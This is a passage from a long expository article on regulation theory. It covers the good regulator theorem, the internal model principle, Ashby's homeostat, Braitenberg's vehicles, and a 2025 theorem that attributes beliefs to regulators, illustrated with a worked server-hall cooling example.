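The theorem also does not show how a regulator arrives at its responses. Wentworth interprets it to mean that the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response from that state alone. The regulator need not actually carry out those steps. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* likewise classes the original theorem and its own extension as results about behaviour, which imply nothing about internal structure except that it must be compatible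 with that behaviour.

Conant and Ashby ended their paper by declaring that it was no longer in question whether the brain models its environment. In their sense of "model", this means only that a brain that regulated perfectly and without needless randomness would give one response to each situation. They also described the theorem as the foundation of a "theoretical neurology". It seems too weak for that, because an experimenter who knew the theorem and opened up such a brain still would not know what to look for.

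### What the regulator sees

Conant and Ashby began their paper with a regulator that senses a disturbance, which also acts on the regulated system. Their proof leaves out the disturbance and uses a rule, p(r|s), that lets the regulator respond differently to each state of the system, as if it could see that state perfectly. They presented the omission as a strength because the theorem would then cover several arrangements of regulator and system. Wentworth objects that they replaced one problem with another without pointing out that the two are not equivalent. If the regulator receives the state directly, it is not very surprising that its response is a function of the state.

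The assumption is also easy to violate. Suppose the cooling agent has a meter that reports whether the load is heavy, but misses one heavy load in ten. The agent does best by trusting the meter, so it runs the fans fast for most heavy loads and slow for the rest. Its response is therefore not a function of the hall's state, and the air sometimes reaches 29 °C. The agent is doing as well as it can with this meter, but it is not a model of the hall by the theorem's definition.

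Wentworth shows how to repair part of this. The original proof still works if the regulator sees only the disturbance and the disturbance completely determines the state of the system. The theorem then has a little more content. If a job training an AI model and a job rendering video put out the same heat and leave the hall in the same state, the simplest optimal regulator must respond to both in the same way, even though it could tell them apart.

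When a regulator has incomplete information, like the agent with the faulty meter, what matters is the probability of each state given the reading. Wentworth proved that the simplest regulator that maximizes expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) responds differently to two readings only if they imply different probabilities for the states. He was not sure that this held for entropy. A regulator can find the best response to each reading separately for utility but not for entropy, because entropy depends on the distribution of all the outcomes together. The best temperature under a light load, for example, can depend on how often the hall ends up at 24 °C for other reasons. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result for entropy, and also allows the outcome to depend on chance as well as on the state and the response. Wentworth's post goes on to a different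 theorem, about a regulator that has to store information before it knows its goal.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

Entropy measures only how consistent the outcomes are, so ranking regulators by entropy can put the worse one first. In the fan table, an agent that always runs the fans fast gets 20, 21, 22 and 22 °C in the four states, all within the 18 to 27 °C range that the service agreement requires, and its entropy is 1.5 bits. An agent that always runs them slow overheats the servers a quarter of the time, but it scores better because its entropy is only 0.81 bits.

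A critic commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly complained that minimizing entropy narrows the distribution of outcomes but does not determine where its centre should be, and could not see how this amounted to regulation. The post's author replied that low entropy is often necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching a goal. For instance, a thermostat could average 25 °C while letting the room vary between −25 and 75 °C, and a better thermostat would narrow that range. This defence is fair when the goal is a single value, but when the goal is a range, as in the service agreement, variation inside the range does no harm.

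Part of the theorem also holds under the goal-set criterion, which Conant and Ashby had set aside in favour of entropy. If every response that a regulator might give in a state leads to an acceptable outcome, it can always give the same one, so its response can still be a function of the state. But the possible responses in a given state no longer have to lead to the same outcome. Under a light load in cool weather, the agent could choose at random between 20 and 22 °C each time without breaching the agreement. Since fast fans are acceptable in all four states, the agent could also run them fast in every state, which would make the function constant.

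### The model as a partition

Critics have mostly asked whether the simplest optimal regulator should be called a model. A 2022 blog post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Crutchfield is more sympathetic. In *Requisite Complexity*, he connects the 1970 paper with later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory, and regards today's research on complex systems as reviving and extending cybernetics.

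The theorem has a useful reading that doesn't depend on the word "model". Any function from states to responses partitions the states into groups, one for each response, with every state in exactly one group. Virgo and colleagues describe a model in Conant and Ashby's sense as, roughly, a coarse-grained version of the regulated system, and a partition is such a coarse-graining. It shows which differences between states affect what the regulator does.

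For the cooling agent, one group contains the two light loads and the other contains the heavy load. The empty hall can go in either. So the agent must distinguish heavy loads from light ones, but it can ignore the weather. Identifying one of four equally likely states would take 2 bits, but the agent needs only a meter that gives a single yes-or-no reading. An agent whose sensors cannot separate a heavy load from a light one will fall short of the optimum, however much computing power it has. A designer can use this reading of the theorem to decide what to measure, whereas the law of requisite variety only counts responses.

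As with the law of requisite variety, however, a designer must already know the table to work out which states need different responses. The agent can then run on the finished partition, so the designer may do all the modelling. If the agent learns by trial and error instead, modelling may be unnecessary.

The partition is also less definite than it looks, because Conant and Ashby's notion of simplicity rules out randomness but not needless distinctions. Suppose the fans had a medium speed that also gave 22 °C under a light load in warm weather. Under that load, a rule that used slow fans in cool weather and medium fans in warm weather would be optimal and free of randomness, so it would count as one of the simplest, even though it separates two states that the agent could treat alike. To get the coarsest partition, one must also require the regulator to use as few groups as possible.

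The other reason is that equally good regulators can sort the same states differently. In the six-disturbance game, a regulator that holds the outcome to 0 or 1 groups the disturbances as {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. One that holds it to 0 or 3 groups them as {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Both are optimal when the disturbances are equally likely. All the optimal regulators separate 0, 2 and 4 from one another, and likewise 1, 3 and 5, and these are the only distinctions a regulator must make to be optimal.

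The distinctions a regulator must make depend on its goal as well as on the system it regulates. If the cooling agent only has to keep the temperature within the service agreement, it can run the fans fast all the time and distinguish nothing. If, with the same hall and fans, it must also save electricity by running them slowly whenever that is safe, it has to detect heavy loads. A designer who does not yet know the agent's goal therefore cannot say which states it may safely treat alike.

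### A theorem without time

The theorem describes a single move, in which the system takes a state, the regulator responds and an outcome follows. Conant and Ashby allowed the variables to depend on earlier events, so one could treat a whole day's weather as one state and a whole day's fan settings as one response. But the theorem would then show only that the simplest optimal regulator has one fan schedule for each kind of day, and would leave open whether it needs an internal variable that rises and falls with the outdoor temperature.

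The critic of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* raised this too, objecting that the setup leaves out time, the outcome's effect on the system, and the regulator's ability to see the outcome, all of which an ordinary room thermostat depends on. The post's author conceded that the setup was a toy model and, for systems that change continuously over time, pointed the critic to a similar result from control theory, the internal model principle.

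## 1976: the internal model principle

The internal model principle covers regulators that work over time against a lasting disturbance. In its original form, it applies to linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. If a linear controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the plant's parameters shift slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. Francis and Wonham proved this for systems with many inputs and outputs in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), and later work often cites their follow-up paper, *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

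The copy is a disturbance model in the sense defined earlier, and it does not have to describe the plant. Unlike the good regulator theorem, the principle is about the controller's internal dynamics.

### An integrator stores the disturbance

Let x be the deviation of the inlet temperature from its target, u the controller's action and d a constant disturbance, with

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + d.

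If d = 1 and the controller does nothing, x climbs to 10. Under proportional control, u = −0.4x, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1, and x settles at 2. It cannot settle at 0, because at 0 the controller would do nothing and the disturbance would push the temperature up again.

The second controller adds an integrator, which stores the running sum q of the deviations: q(t+1) = q(t) + x(t). This controller sets u = −0.4x − 0.1q. Starting from x = 0 and q = 0, the two controllers behave as follows.

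| Step | x, proportional only | x, with integrator | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 5.73 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 10.06 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 10.05 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Since q keeps changing unless x is zero, the system can come to rest only at x = 0. At that point, −0.1q must cancel d, so q must be 10. If d were 3, q would settle at 30, so an engineer could read the size of the disturbance from q. The 10 is also the sum of all past deviations. As Ashby had argued, those deviations are the controller's only source of information about the disturbance. The integrator stores that information, which allows the deviations to stop.

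When the deviation is the controller's only input, a short proof shows that some such memory is necessary. While x stays at zero, the controller receives only zeros but must keep producing u = −1, so its internal state has to generate that output. In a linear controller, this requires a state that holds its value when the input is zero, as an integrator does. A leaky integrator, q(t+1) = 0.9q(t) + x(t), would lose its value and the deviation would return. With the same gains, x settles at 0.67, which is better than 2 but not zero.

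The condition about shifting parameters rules out controllers that reach zero in other ways. For example, the controller u = −0.4x − 1 has no memory, but its preset term cancels d = 1 exactly. If the cooling equipment wears and delivers only 90% of each action, however, x settles at about 0.22. A cause-controlled regulator that measures d and subtracts it has the same weakness. With the integrator, q rises to 11.1 under the same wear and x returns to zero. Francis and Wonham proved that robust regulation, which means removing a lasting disturbance exactly from a plant that may change, requires both an internal model and feedback of the regulated variable. Such feedback is the error control that Conant and Ashby had called primitive.

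The equation for q contains nothing about the plant. The same controller would still bring x to zero if the coefficient 0.9 were replaced by any value between −0.65 and 1.3, a range that includes plants whose temperature would run away without control. The gains do depend on the plant, because they have to keep the loop stable. With the same integrator but −0.6q in place of −0.1q, the temperature would swing back and forth by growing amounts. Lecture notes from Purdue University list stability as a separate condition and give an example in which the error diverges because the loop is unstable. The designer therefore needs only rough knowledge of the plant, and the controller doesn't have to contain it.

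### A daily cycle needs an oscillator

Suppose instead that d rises and falls between −1 and 1 every 24 steps, like the outdoor temperature over a day. Proportional control leaves x swinging by 1.9 in each direction. Adding the integrator increases the swing to 2.3 because its response lags behind the cycle. By the same argument as before, a controller that holds x at zero must produce a 24-step cycle while receiving only zeros. With zero input, an integrator can produce only a constant, and an oscillator with a different period would produce the wrong cycle.

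An oscillator with the right period is

q(t+1) = 1.932q(t) − q(t−1) + x(t),

where 1.932 is twice the cosine of 15°, the angle for one step out of 24. When x is zero, q repeats every 24 steps with whatever size and timing it already has. With u = −0.6x(t) − 0.1[q(t) − q(t−1)], the loop is stable and x dies away. The controller now stores two numbers, q(t) and q(t−1), because it has to match both the size of the cycle and its timing.

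The designer must supply the period in advance. If the disturbance actually repeats every 25 steps, this controller leaves a swing of about 0.2, compared with 1.4 for the same proportional gain without the oscillator. A slightly wrong model therefore still reduces the error but no longer removes it. In *Regulation without calibration* (2025), Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues regard this need for an exact copy as unrealistic. They contrast it with integral control, which most industrial controllers use and which needs no calibration because a constant signal has no period to specify. A controller can also estimate the period while it runs, but they argue that the history of adaptive control shows such adaptation reduces robustness.

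A controller needs no model of a disturbance that dies out, because a stable loop removes its effects anyway. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) therefore requires the controller to contain only the unstable dynamics of the signal generator, meaning those that do not fade. It also notes that its general condition may be too strong when there are disturbances but no reference signals for the regulated variable to follow.

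If there are several regulated variables, the controller needs more than one copy. An integrator that added up the deviations at two inlets would stop changing when one inlet was a degree too warm and the other a degree too cool. This is why Francis and Wonham called for a "suitably reduplicated model". *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) proves a matching result for a broader class of linear systems. If the loop is stable and the number of regulated variables is finite, a controller regulates robustly if and only if it contains a copy for each variable.

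This lets us calculate how large the model has to be. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) uses a design that stores (2k + 1) × n numbers to remove a constant and k cycles from n regulated variables. To remove a constant, a daily cycle and a twelve-hour cycle from both temperature and humidity, the cooling agent would need to store 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. This total does not depend on the number of racks and pumps in the hall, although the part of the controller that stabilizes the loop may need to store more numbers.

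### The abstract version and its four assumptions

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a version of the internal model principle for automata, which move from state to state by fixed rules and need not be linear. Hepburn and Wonham later extended it to smooth nonlinear systems. This generality has attracted people who study AI agents. The Alignment Forum post *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation* grew out of its author's interest in whether the principle is a selection theorem. A selection theorem describes the structure that agents must have if some process selects them for success.

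Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the abstract version and separate its assumptions. For systems that run without input, they define a model as a rule that assigns each state of the modelled system to one state of the model, uses every state of the model and stays correct as both systems move forward in time. Suppose the environment is a clock with 24 states, one for each hour. A 12-hour counter is a model of it, because 3:00 and 15:00 share a state and so do their successors, 4:00 and 16:00. A device with only the states "day" and "night" is not a model of it, because "day" is sometimes followed by "day" and sometimes by "night". Conant and Ashby's state-map model could merge any states, but this definition requires the successors of merged states to merge as well.

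A device with only one state still passes, because it merges all the environment's states into one. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, excludes such cases by adding a condition called detectability. It requires the controller's states over time to distinguish every state of the environment, which makes the copy one-to-one.

Baltieri and colleagues identify four assumptions:

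- The environment generates the disturbances by itself. The plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller reads the plant.
- The controller succeeds. From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and never leaves them.
- Once on target, the controller runs open loop, so its next state depends only on its present state and no longer on what it reads.
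- Once on target, each state of the environment fixes the state of the whole system, including the plant and the controller.

The first three imply that the controller, once on target, models the whole system, including itself. The fourth is also needed to conclude that the controller models the environment, which is what people usually take the principle to mean.

The integrator satisfies all four if it reaches the target exactly instead of only approaching it. With u = −1.9x − q, the deviation is zero within two steps from any start, and q then equals d. The environment's only state is the constant d, which determines the values of both x (zero) and q (equal to d). While x is zero, the controller's rule reduces to q(t+1) = q(t), which is also the rule d follows.

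**An independent environment.** The weather does not depend on what the cooling agent does, but the computing load might, if a scheduler moves jobs away from hot racks. There would then be no self-contained source of disturbances for the controller to copy. The controller could still be a model of the whole system, because proving that requires only that nothing outside the system influences it.

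The theorem applies only to controllers that succeed completely, so it implies nothing about one that misses its target once a year or reaches it only from most starting states. The good regulator theorem has the same limitation. If a hall stays on target whatever the controller does, even an unplugged clock on the wall satisfies the first three assumptions and counts as a model of the entire system. Baltieri and colleagues call such models trivial, because the clock's state gives no information about anything else.

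**Open loop on target.** The theorem assumes that nothing drives the controller from outside when there is no error, an assumption that comes from error feedback. Baltieri and colleagues consider it quite strong and point out that many control strategies violate it. For example, a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin around its target must keep reacting while the system is on target, because the noise never stops. The controller then still has inputs, and by their definition a system with inputs cannot be a model of an environment without any, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

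A cause-controlled agent also violates the assumption. If it reads an outdoor thermometer and adjusts the chilled water accordingly, it can follow the daily cycle without an internal clock, because the thermometer's readings already vary with that cycle.

In a 2018 note, Wonham shows how to derive the open-loop condition from robustness instead of assuming it. Suppose regulation stays perfect while the parameters of the environment and the plant vary, and suppose these variations can move the environment and the plant through all their states while the controller's state stays the same. The equations then give the controller the same next state every time, so the next state cannot depend on anything outside the controller. But this replaces one strong assumption with another, since small changes in a real plant are unlikely to take it through all its states.

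**No leftover history.** Suppose two cooling units each have an integrator connected to the same thermometer, and their outputs add up. Both integrators change by the same amount at every step, so any initial difference between them lasts forever. Once the temperature reaches its target, both integrators stop changing, but the same heat load can leave them split 5–5 or 8–2. No rule can therefore assign one controller state to each environment state. The pair still models the whole system, and the sum of the two integrators still encodes the disturbance, but their difference depends only on their starting values.

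Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate in practice, and treat the result without it as the stronger one. The assumption is natural in a linear system because, if the loop of plant and controller is stable, the effects of the starting state fade and only the environment's influence remains. The two integrators violate it because their difference never fades. Wonham includes the condition in what he calls internal stability, and compares the environment to an orchestra and the plant and controller to "an attentive but passive audience". A nonlinear system can more easily break the condition, for example if a valve can stick in either of two positions and the hall can stay on target in both cases.

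Even when all four assumptions hold, the "internal" model is a correspondence that an analyst draws between two systems. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish this correspondence from an identifiable mechanism inside the controller. They also prove that it lets an observer attribute beliefs to the controller. The environment in the theorem is what Wonham called a "convenient fiction", a way for the designer to specify which signals the controller must handle. For example, an integrator models a constant signal, whether that signal represents a heat load or a leaking valve.

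### Nonlinear plants

Integral action also works well for nonlinear plants. An integrator's output stays constant only when its input, the error, is zero, so every resting state of the loop has zero error, whatever the plant's equations are. According to Bin and colleagues, if the controlled plant is locally stable without the disturbance, a stable resting state still exists under small constant disturbances and small changes to the plant, including nonlinear changes.

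Cycles are harder to cancel because a nonlinear plant can distort them. If the heat entering the hall includes a small term that depends on the square of the weather's swing, a 24-hour cycle also produces a 12-hour one, since sin²(t) = ½ − ½cos(2t). A controller with only a 24-hour oscillator cannot cancel the 12-hour cycle. The designer could add a 12-hour oscillator, but another distortion would produce an eight-hour cycle, and so on.

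Bin and colleagues use this to prove that some problems have no robust solution. They consider controllers with smooth equations and finitely many stored numbers, and a very simple plant whose rate of change is sin(t) + u. The argument has four steps:

1. Add to the plant an arbitrarily small continuous term that depends on the state of the disturbance. By choosing this term, one can add any sufficiently small mixture of a constant and the first N cycles, with periods equal to the original period divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on.
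2. It takes 2N + 1 numbers to specify such a mixture, one for the constant and two for each cycle.
3. To keep the error at zero for all these plants, the controller must be able to generate the exact opposite of every mixture while its input is zero. Only its starting state can determine which one it generates.
4. A smooth system with m stored numbers, counting those of the disturbance, cannot produce a family of outputs that takes more than m numbers to specify. Choosing N so that 2N + 1 exceeds m gives a contradiction.

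This argument assumes the designer knows the original frequency exactly, so even perfect knowledge of the disturbance's source is not enough when the plant may distort the signal in unforeseen ways. The theorem does not exclude controllers that switch abruptly or have infinitely many states, such as those that store a whole period of a signal. But Bin and colleagues point out that building such a controller may require approximations that spoil the exact result.

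For a fairly general class of nonlinear plants, some controller always removes the error completely if the plant exactly matches its description. If it doesn't match, a controller with oscillators can still remove cycles at the oscillators' frequencies from the error, leaving only other cycles, as long as the loop stays stable and settles into a repeating pattern with the assumed period. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, concludes that a complete nonlinear version of the principle, with the same guarantees, is not generally available.

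### Noise and small errors

Random noise prevents a controller from holding x at exactly zero, because it can respond to each shock only after the shock arrives. In a linear system, however, the average deviation follows the same equations as the deviation without noise. A controller that senses only the deviation therefore still needs an integrator to bring the average to zero under a constant disturbance.

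The integrator also makes x vary more under random shocks, because it reacts to shocks that have already passed. If each step adds an independent shock with a standard deviation of 1, x in the example has a standard deviation of 1.15 under proportional control, which has no disturbance model, and 1.27 with the integrator. The integrator therefore gives a lower mean squared error only if the constant disturbance is larger than about 0.26.

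A regulator that is allowed a small error may not need a model even without noise. Bin and colleagues use the term approximate regulation when the error only has to end up below some bound, and practical regulation when a designer can make that bound as small as desired by adjusting the controller. Under proportional control with gain g, the example settles at

x = d / (0.1 + g).

With x in degrees, a gain of 0.4 gives an error of 2 degrees when d = 1. If the target is 22.5 °C, the middle of the range in the service agreement, the error can be as large as 4.5 degrees. The proportional controller can therefore handle any constant disturbance up to 2.25 without storing anything.

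Raising the gain reduces the error, but the loop is no longer stable at a gain of 1.9, so for d = 1 the error always stays above 0.5. A gain of 1.8 brings it down to 0.53 but doubles the standard deviation due to noise, from 1.15 to 2.29. At that gain, a disturbance that switches between 1 and −1 at every step makes the system swing by 10 in each direction, compared with 0.67 at the original gain. Wonham makes the same point about classical control, writing that feedback alone can shrink the error only through high gain, whereas feedback with an internal model can remove it at moderate gain.

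The floor of 0.5 comes from the one-step delay between reading the temperature and changing it. If the controller in an otherwise similar plant could respond instantly and with unlimited force, a high enough gain would make the error as small as desired without a disturbance model. Real sensors and pumps have delays, so the smallest error a designer can get this way depends on the equipment.

Ruffini proposes replacing the principle with one that covers inexact regulation. He measures a regulator's success by how much more compressible the system's output is with the regulator than without it. If the regulator makes the shortest program that produces the output Δ bits shorter, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the amount of information their descriptions share. Large improvements with little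 shared information are therefore improbable, and Ruffini treats shared information as a model.

The theorem does not require linearity or an exact copy, but its probabilities come from a theoretical prior that favours short programs, not from how often such regulators occur in practice. M also cannot be much larger than the length of the regulator's program. Engineers often build cut-off switches, which have very short programs yet can turn a complicated output into a constant one. The theorem shows only that such cases are improbable under the theoretical prior.

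Sepulchre and colleagues suggest relaxing the goal in another way, by regulating discrete events instead of the whole path of a variable. They cite a 1995 experiment in which Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, the timing of its spikes soon varied from trial to trial, but when they repeated an irregular current, the spikes came at almost the same times each time. Many different voltage paths can produce the same sequence of spikes, so a controller that only has to get the events right should need less exact calibration. For the cooling agent, the event that matters might be the inlet air crossing 27 °C. Sepulchre and colleagues illustrate the idea with pendulums and electrical circuits, but acknowledge that a theory of event regulation does not yet exist.

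## Regulators with no visible model, 1948 to 2025

Some regulators work although nobody has built a model into them. Ashby built the best-known early example, the homeostat, 22 years before he and Conant published their theorem. The index to *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1948) has the entry "Homeostat works", and Ashby (1952) described the machine in full in *Design for a Brain*. He wanted to explain how animals learn. A kitten may spit at the first fire it meets or almost walk into it, but later it settles where it is comfortably warm. Ashby asked what kind of machine could improve its own behaviour in this way.

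### The homeostat

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, turning their magnets. The positions of the four magnets are the essential variables. With some settings of the connections between units, a magnet pushed aside returns to the centre, while with others the magnets swing further and further out.

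Each unit also has a rotary switch with 25 positions, which gives the four units together 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the connection strengths for these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves to its next position. It moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Ashby later described this "hunt and stick" method in general terms. In one test on a single unit, he reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch passed through three unstable settings before it reached a stable one.

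The machine therefore has two feedback loops. One corrects small pushes, and the other changes the settings of the first when it stops working. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) matches the loops to the frequent small shocks and occasional lasting changes in conditions that Ashby thought many organisms face. Ashby compared the machine with an autopilot. If someone connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot keeps making a slight roll worse. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but a large roll would make it change settings until one levelled the aircraft.

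The second loop can deal with disturbances that the designer never listed. After finishing the machine, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together. The old settings became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, those settings were unstable too. The homeostat needs only a signal that an essential variable is out of bounds, and no information about the cause of the disturbance.

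The designer also has less to specify. Ashby estimated that a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly to make a linear system with a thousand variables stable, but needs to specify only about six items for a machine built like the homeostat, however many variables it has.

The homeostat has to make errors to find its settings, so it cannot cope with an environment in which the first error is fatal. Ashby gave the example of a relay that releases a powerful spring when the magnets pass through some arbitrary position, which the machine gets no warning to avoid. The bounds that trigger the search must also be in the right place. He compared a machine with badly placed bounds to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had several times found her leaning against a hot stove. A cooling agent that worked like the homeostat would let the server hall overheat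 whenever it tried a bad setting, which few operators would accept.

The homeostat has no world model, because no part of it predicts what an untried setting would do. It has no disturbance model either, and the internal model principle does not require one here, because Ashby pushed the magnets only briefly.

### The price in search time

Suppose a regulator must get 20 on-off switches into the right positions by changing them at random. If its only signal is whether all 20 are right, each trial has one chance in 2²⁰ of success, so the search takes 1,048,576 trials on average, or about a month at the homeostat's pace. If each switch has its own signal, the regulator can get one right and leave it there before moving to the next. Each switch takes two trials on average, so the whole search takes about 40, or a minute or two. If all 20 switches can search at the same time, about six rounds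 are enough.

These figures follow from formulas that Ashby gave for N variables, each with probability p of becoming stable in any one trial. If all must succeed at once, the search takes 1/pᴺ trials on average, and if they succeed one after another it takes N/p. His example has a thousand variables, a probability of one half and one trial a second. The first formula gives about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries and the second 33 minutes, although the book prints 8 minutes. Ashby concluded that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". He returned to the point in his notebooks, and the index to *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1951) has an entry on "the necessity for achieving success by stages".

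Searching in stages works only if the problem divides into parts that do not interfere with one another. If changing the seventh switch can make the third one wrong again, the regulator loses its earlier progress. A designer who gives each switch its own signal must know which variable each switch affects, and builds that knowledge into the wiring. The regulator then has no visible model, but it is fast because its wiring reflects facts about the environment.

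Complete separation also has a disadvantage. Ashby cited an experiment in which G. Parker alternately fed a sea anemone meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of the mouth. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side rejected the paper. When Parker switched to the other side, the anemone again accepted both, and that side had to learn from the beginning.

The homeostat also keeps no record of settings that worked before, so when it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first. Ashby showed that it can find a single setting that works in both if the two alternate, but this quickly becomes impractical with more environments. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and the chances are independent, only one in 10ᴺ suits N environments. A search that takes one second on average for one environment would take about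 a minute and a half for three, and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

A regulator that stored a separate setting for each of the twenty environments could find them all, one at a time, in about 20 seconds. But it would need memory and some way to tell the environments apart, and its setting would then be a function of its environment. That function is a state-map model, even though the regulator found every entry by trial and error.

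### Vehicles, robots and evolved agents

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of simple machines whose behaviour tempts observers to use psychological language. The simplest has one sensor and one motor, and it moves faster when the sensor detects more of something, such as heat. If it drives three times as fast in warm places as in cool ones, and covers equal distances in each, it spends three quarters of its time in the cool places. The machine has no map, memory or target temperature, but it seems to prefer the cold.

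The next vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the motor nearer a lamp runs faster and the vehicle turns away. Braitenberg called this fear. With the wires crossed, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up, which he called aggression. In a review of the book, Shalizi highlights its law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", meaning that it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it. The vehicles are therefore a warning against inferring a complicated interior from complicated behaviour.

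Engineers have built machines along similar lines. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a robot that reconfigures itself at random when its essential variables leave their bounds. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against giving robots a central model of the world. His control systems consist of layers that each connect perception directly to action, with no central system coordinating them. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), Brooks remarked that critics often read this as a case for "absolutely no representation". His argument leaves room for smaller, local models.

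In 2003, Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that had evolved, rather than been designed, to sort objects into categories by moving about while sensing them. Nobody had given the agent a model, but this does not prove that it lacked one, because artificial evolution could have produced something that works like a model. Virgo and colleagues rightly hedge when they cite Braitenberg's and Beer's work as examples of agents that "apparently" need no internal model.

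These systems contradict the popular reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem more than the theorem itself. If the vehicle's position and heading determine its sensor readings, and its wiring turns each pair of readings into one pair of motor speeds, then its response is a function of the state of its surroundings. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the vehicle would be a model of those surroundings, but it has nothing that could stand in for them when the readings stop. The vehicle doesn't need to remember where the lamp is because its light keeps arriving, but if the lamp goes out, the vehicle has nothing to steer by.

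### The theorem of 2025

In October 2025, at the Artificial Life conference, Virgo and colleagues presented a theorem that covers both regulators that seem to have a model and those that don't. The theorem uses attributed models, which are beliefs that an observer assigns to a regulator.

The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's state determines its action. The environment's state and that action determine the environment's next state and the reading the agent receives. The agent's state and that reading determine the agent's next state. Nothing is random, so the agent's state x and the environment's state y, written as the pair (x, y), determine everything that follows.

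For example, an agent can regulate the six-disturbance game by trying responses until one works. The environment's state is the disturbance, which persists, and the agent's state is its current response, 0, 2 or 4. The outcome is the remainder when the sum of the disturbance and the response is divided by 6. The agent reads "good" if the outcome is 0 or 1, and "bad" otherwise. After a good reading it keeps its response, and after a bad one it moves to the next, returning to 0 after 4. Like the homeostat, it keeps no record of the disturbance.

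The observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state. Here G contains the six of the 18 pairs that give an outcome of 0 or 1. Because G consists of pairs, the observer can use it to set a requirement on the environment, such as a room's temperature, or on the agent itself, such as a cow's blood temperature.

A system in the good set G may not stay there. A server hall at 26 °C is within its limits, but if the cooling is off and a large job has just started, it will soon exceed them. The theorem therefore also uses a regulating set R, which must contain at least one pair, lie entirely inside G and be closed. Closed means that a system that starts in R never leaves it. An agent counts as a good regulator if such a set exists. In the example, all of G is a regulating set, because every pair in it produces a good reading and the response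 then stays the same.

The belief map ψ assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that R pairs with it:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

| Agent's response | Disturbances that ψ assigns to it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 3 |

An observer can therefore interpret an agent that is playing 4 as believing that the disturbance is 2 or 3. This interpretation is justified only if the assigned sets change as a careful person's beliefs would. A person who knows that the environment is in one of several states, takes an action and receives a reading can discard every state that would have produced a different reading, then work out which state each remaining one leads to. The new belief must include all of these resulting states. It may also include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the person to forget information.

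The central lemma is that R is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently in this sense. The proof follows a single time step:

1. Suppose R is closed. Take any agent state x and any y in ψ(x), so that (x, y) is in R. The agent acts, the environment moves to y′ and sends a reading, and the agent moves to x′.
2. Since the system cannot leave R, the pair (x′, y′) is in R, so y′ is in ψ(x′).
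3. This is true for every y in ψ(x) that could have produced the reading. The new belief therefore includes every environment state that the careful person would still consider possible, so the update is consistent.
4. Conversely, suppose the beliefs always update consistently. From any pair (x, y) in R, the new environment state y′ is one that the new belief has to include. So y′ is in ψ(x′), which means that (x′, y′) is in R, and R is closed.

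Both properties fail together in a faulty version of the example, where the agent moves to the next response even after a good reading. With a disturbance of 2 and a response of 4, the outcome is good, but the agent then switches to 0, the outcome becomes 2, and the system leaves R. The assigned belief also jumps from "2 or 3" to "0 or 1", although the reading gave no reason to rule out 2 or 3.

The observer can treat the good set G in the same way, by assigning to each agent state the environment states that would satisfy the goal. Since R lies inside G, every environment state the agent is interpreted as believing possible satisfies its goal. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as an agent that has beliefs about its environment, updates them consistently and acts so that, according to those beliefs, it will always meet its goal. The converse also holds when the beliefs are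 about the environment the agent actually faces.

The regulator doesn't have to be optimal or simple, or observe its whole environment. An earlier result by Baltieri and colleagues on the internal model principle did require the controller to observe the plant fully. Even an organism that regulates only its own body has, in this sense, a model of its surroundings.

An agent counts as a good regulator if the system stays in the good set forever from even one starting pair. If the good set contains only cool places, Braitenberg's first vehicle has no regulating set, because it keeps driving through warm ones, so the theorem does not apply to it. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with randomness.

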